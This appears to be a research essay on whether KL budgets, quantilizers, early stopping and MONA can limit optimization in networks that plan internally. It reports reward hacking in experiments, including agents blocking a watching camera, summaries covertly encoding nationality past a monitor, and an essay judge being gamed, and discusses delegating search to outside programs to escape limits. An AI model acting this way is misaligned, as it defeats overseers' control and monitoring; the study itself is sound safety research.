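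A network could also search with much less computation by choosing in stages. Suppose it writes 256 tokens in 16 blocks and picks the best of four candidates for each block. It internally generates only as much text as four complete responses contain, although the blocks could combine in over four billion ways. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the best-of-4 figure, 0.64 nats, times the number of blocks. For 16 blocks, that limit is 10.2 nats, so the search can still use up a 10-nat budget.

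Internal search can't apply more selection pressure than a KL budget permits. A probability-ratio cap also limits it, and the cap's bound on expected harm holds whether the network does no search or compares a billion plans. These are mathematical facts about the network's outputs, so they don't need experimental support.

The budget may still permit too much, since 10 nats can be enough to make a one-in-a-million exploit the usual outcome. Internal search also makes a network more likely to find such an exploit. Ordinary training can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred, so an exploit that never turns up in training may stay rare. But a network that can work out what would earn reward can find an exploit it has never tried.

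### What the budget leaves out

A KL budget doesn't count search that the reference model already does, so the measured amount of optimization depends on how long developers let the reference model think. Suppose a reference model writes out one attempt after another, checks each, and stops when one passes its check. Each attempt has a 1% chance of passing. With room for 10 attempts, the model succeeds 9.6% of the time, and with room for 500 it succeeds 99.3% of the time. If developers give the reference model and the trained model the same limit, and the two behave identically, the divergence is zero whether that limit is 10 or 500 attempts. If they instead compare a trained model that has room for 500 attempts with a reference model that has room for 10, the divergence is at least 2.3 nats.

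This matters most when the reference policy is capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers a quantilizer that draws from a language model prompted to act as a good and extremely capable person. The model might play a biologist whose invention has harmful side effects. As q shrinks, the quantilizer reaches rarer outputs, which could include those of a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. One commenter argued that the main weakness is unsafe training data, and that the statistical trade-off between power and safety is fairly unimportant. The ideal imitator that Cohen and colleagues studied has a similar weakness. It assigns some probability to suddenly switching to seeking reward, and the penalty for that switch doesn't grow with the amount of searching that follows.

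A network can also improve its judgement without using more of the budget. Suppose an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance under the reference policy, and two networks each pick the best of 1,000 imagined responses, which uses 5.9 nats of the budget in both cases. One network can't tell the exploit from an ordinary answer, so it produces the exploit 0.1% of the time. The other predicts exactly what the verifier will accept, so it ranks the exploit first and produces it 63% of the time. More accurate judgement could equally help a network find honest solutions, so this is a problem mainly when the network judges by a flawed proxy.

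Two practical details can also loosen the limit. First, researchers often average divergence over prompts, as Beirami and colleagues do in one of their definitions. A network with an average budget of 10 nats could then match the reference policy on nine prompts out of ten and use 100 nats on the tenth, enough to choose among more than 10⁴³ candidates. Second, a limit applied only during training covers only the prompts that occur there. A network that has learned to search can work out a new plan on a new prompt, while one that has learned a habit may do nothing unusual. Cohen and colleagues' built-in budget avoided this second problem because it applied in every conversation.

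A KL penalty can allow far more. In UK AISI's training runs, the reward for a pass could offset the penalty on roughly 200 nats of divergence, which in principle is enough to choose the best of about 10⁸⁷ candidates.

### Thresholds and early stopping

The argument works better against satisficing. A plan chosen from a billion alternatives meets a threshold just as well as the first adequate plan the network finds, so the threshold does not penalize the extra search.

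Early stopping caps the number of updates to the weights, but the network can still compute as much as its developers allow when it runs. The Sokoban agent solved more levels when it paused before moving, with no change to its weights. Other frozen models can also do better when they get more time to reason or more rounds to revise their work.

This can lead to reward hacking without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one copy of GPT-3.5 edit 23 human-written college application essays while another copy scored them and gave feedback. They ran five rounds of editing under each of four set-ups, and three human annotators graded every version using the same criteria. The AI judge's scores climbed well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller and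 the human scores of the later versions rose.

The gap was clear only when the author and the judge saw the same amount of the earlier conversation. A judge that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones, so the essays probably didn't contain tricks that would fool any copy of the model. It seems more likely that the judge's standards dropped during the conversation. The experiment directly supports the claim that a proxy score can diverge from true quality while the weights are frozen, but it provides little evidence about internal search, because the optimization took place in a visible exchange of text.

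The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats reward hacking at run time separately from reward hacking during training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tested whether extra reasoning makes it worse. With the weights and prompts fixed, partly misaligned versions of Llama and Falcon showed more internal activity associated with reward hacking when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. In Qwen models, the effect was weaker or reversed. These results are a monitor's readings of internal activity and do not count actual hacks.

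### When the search happens elsewhere

A network can also write a program to do the search, or give the job to another AI. The limits apply only to the network's own outputs, so they don't cover a search run by that program or AI.

A satisficer may be willing to build a maximizer. According to MIRI, quantilizers can potentially avoid this because maximizing is an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. Arbital says the key idea in quantilization is that a quantilizer isn't indifferent between staying as it is and rewriting itself as a maximizer or building a more powerful optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant are less optimistic, pointing out that a quantilizing agent has "no special reason" to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

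Both views can be right, because only the reference policy keeps a quantilizer from delegating. Suppose the reference policy delegates to a powerful optimizer in one of every 100,000 tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer then delegates in at most one of every 1,000. But if the reference policy delegates in 2% of tasks, and those tasks get the highest proxy reward, the same quantilizer delegates every time. MIRI's claim also depends on the reference policy, since it applies to a quantilizer for which delegation is bizarre. Delegation may be ordinary for a reference policy based on software engineers, who write and run optimization programs as part of their jobs.

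The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds, because any harm the optimizer does counts as harm from the action that started it. But the reference policy's expected harm is hard to know. If people have only ever delegated to weak programs, we can learn little from their record about the harm from delegating to a much stronger AI. The rule also doesn't require the optimizer to be a quantilizer.

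Under Arbital's stricter standard, building a second AI that optimizes hard shouldn't count as mild, even if it takes the first AI very little effort, but building one that is equally mild could. The standard also requires the limit to count the optimizing power of any unintended optimizers that arise inside the agent. A KL budget partly meets this requirement, because internal search uses up the budget whenever it moves the network's behaviour away from the reference policy. But it doesn't measure the work of an outside program that the network starts.

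### A maximizer with very little to say

Quantilization's limit on optimization can also be measured in bits. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose instructions can be at most n bits long, give or take a constant number of bits. In this formula, n is about 6.6 when q is 0.01 and about 20 when q is one in a million.

Suppose we draw strategies at random from the reference policy and put them in a long numbered list. At least one of the first 8 × 2ⁿ entries has a 99.97% chance of being in the top 1/2ⁿ by proxy reward. A maximizer can therefore match the quantilizer using n + 3 bits for that entry's number, plus a fixed number of bits to specify the list.

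The comparison also works in the other direction if the reference policy is random enough to produce any given n-bit instruction with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ, for some constant c. A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ picks only from the top q fraction of the ranking, measured by probability. The maximizer's best instruction has at least probability q, so everything the quantilizer picks scores at least as well as that instruction.

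Some critics reject quantilizers because they see them as a way of controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, which AI safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory. But this objection depends on a reference policy that gives every short program a reasonable chance. If the reference policy imitates careful people, the quantilizer can only choose among things that careful people might do. A 0.25-quantilizer then has two bits of influence, about as much as someone who lets a person make four attempts and picks one.

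The number of bits doesn't limit the consequences, though. Choosing between two buttons takes one bit, whatever the buttons do. A 10-nat budget is about 14.4 bits, enough for a network to always write a command that the reference policy writes once in 20,000 attempts. If that command starts a long search on another computer, the budget doesn't limit the search. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds only a few bits of optimization and needs many samples, about a million for 20 bits. That is a fair comparison with using a larger model, but a few bits can still be harmful if they select a short command that starts a powerful process.

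### Removing the reward for long plans

Developers could instead stop rewarding plans that people don't understand. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this. They argue that KL distance isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is, how surprising the policy is or how hard it is to supervise.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to

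reward now + all later rewards,

so it can reinforce the first step of a scheme that pays off much later. MONA replaces this with

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what the action leads to. If the overseer doesn't see how a step will help, the agent gets no reward for the step's later benefits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action.

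They compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both. The first two environments had only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid.

| Task | What ordinary training led to | What MONA led to |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests, then poor code that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better code on hidden tests |
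| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Summaries that secretly encoded nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without knowing nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes | Pushing in one box |

In the loan task, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't flag this. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

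*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original release for a neural network trained on the camera task. The network hacked the reward 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. That version of MONA used ideal approval, calculated from a known good policy. Heath then tried approval from a learned model. The best of these agents never hacked the reward either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it had barely learned the task. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

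The approval must also not depend on what actually happens. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality, so the hacking returned.

MONA's main drawback is that agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and offer it as preparation for much more capable ones. Given today's coding agents, the time to use it may be closer than it seemed in 2025.

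MONA changes which plans earn reward, but it doesn't cap the search itself. Within a single step, an agent could still search hard for something that impresses the overseer or, in the programming task, hard-code the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to manipulate the approval, and they advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge reliably. MONA also doesn't guarantee that a model won't carry out long plans. The model might pursue goals it acquired in some other way, or take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good and discover the rest later. The experiments support the claim that MONA can prevent multi-step hacks in small environments, but none of them examined whether the networks planned internally.

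### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment seems to have trained a planning network under one of these limits and checked whether its search got around the limit. *BOND* comes closest. It trained a small language model to write, in a single attempt, summaries as good as the best of n attempts, with n set to 4, 8 or 16. With a fixed reference policy, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller n. When the reference policy moved along with the model, the reward kept rising, and the model got about the same reward as with a fixed reference for a given divergence from the original model. So a network can learn to reproduce the effect of selection that a program used to do, and the effect still shows up in the KL divergence. But the network may have learned what good summaries look like without comparing candidates, and *BOND* didn't look for internal search or measure rare,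 harmful outputs.

A Sokoban agent would suit a direct test, since researchers can already read its plans. They could add a false target that earns proxy reward but no true reward, then train some agents with a KL budget and others without one. The reference policy could be an agent that rarely pushes boxes onto the false target. The size of the budget would then limit how often agents with a budget could do so. The experiment could show whether the budget weakens planning, and whether agents that plan find the false target sooner than agents that act from habit.
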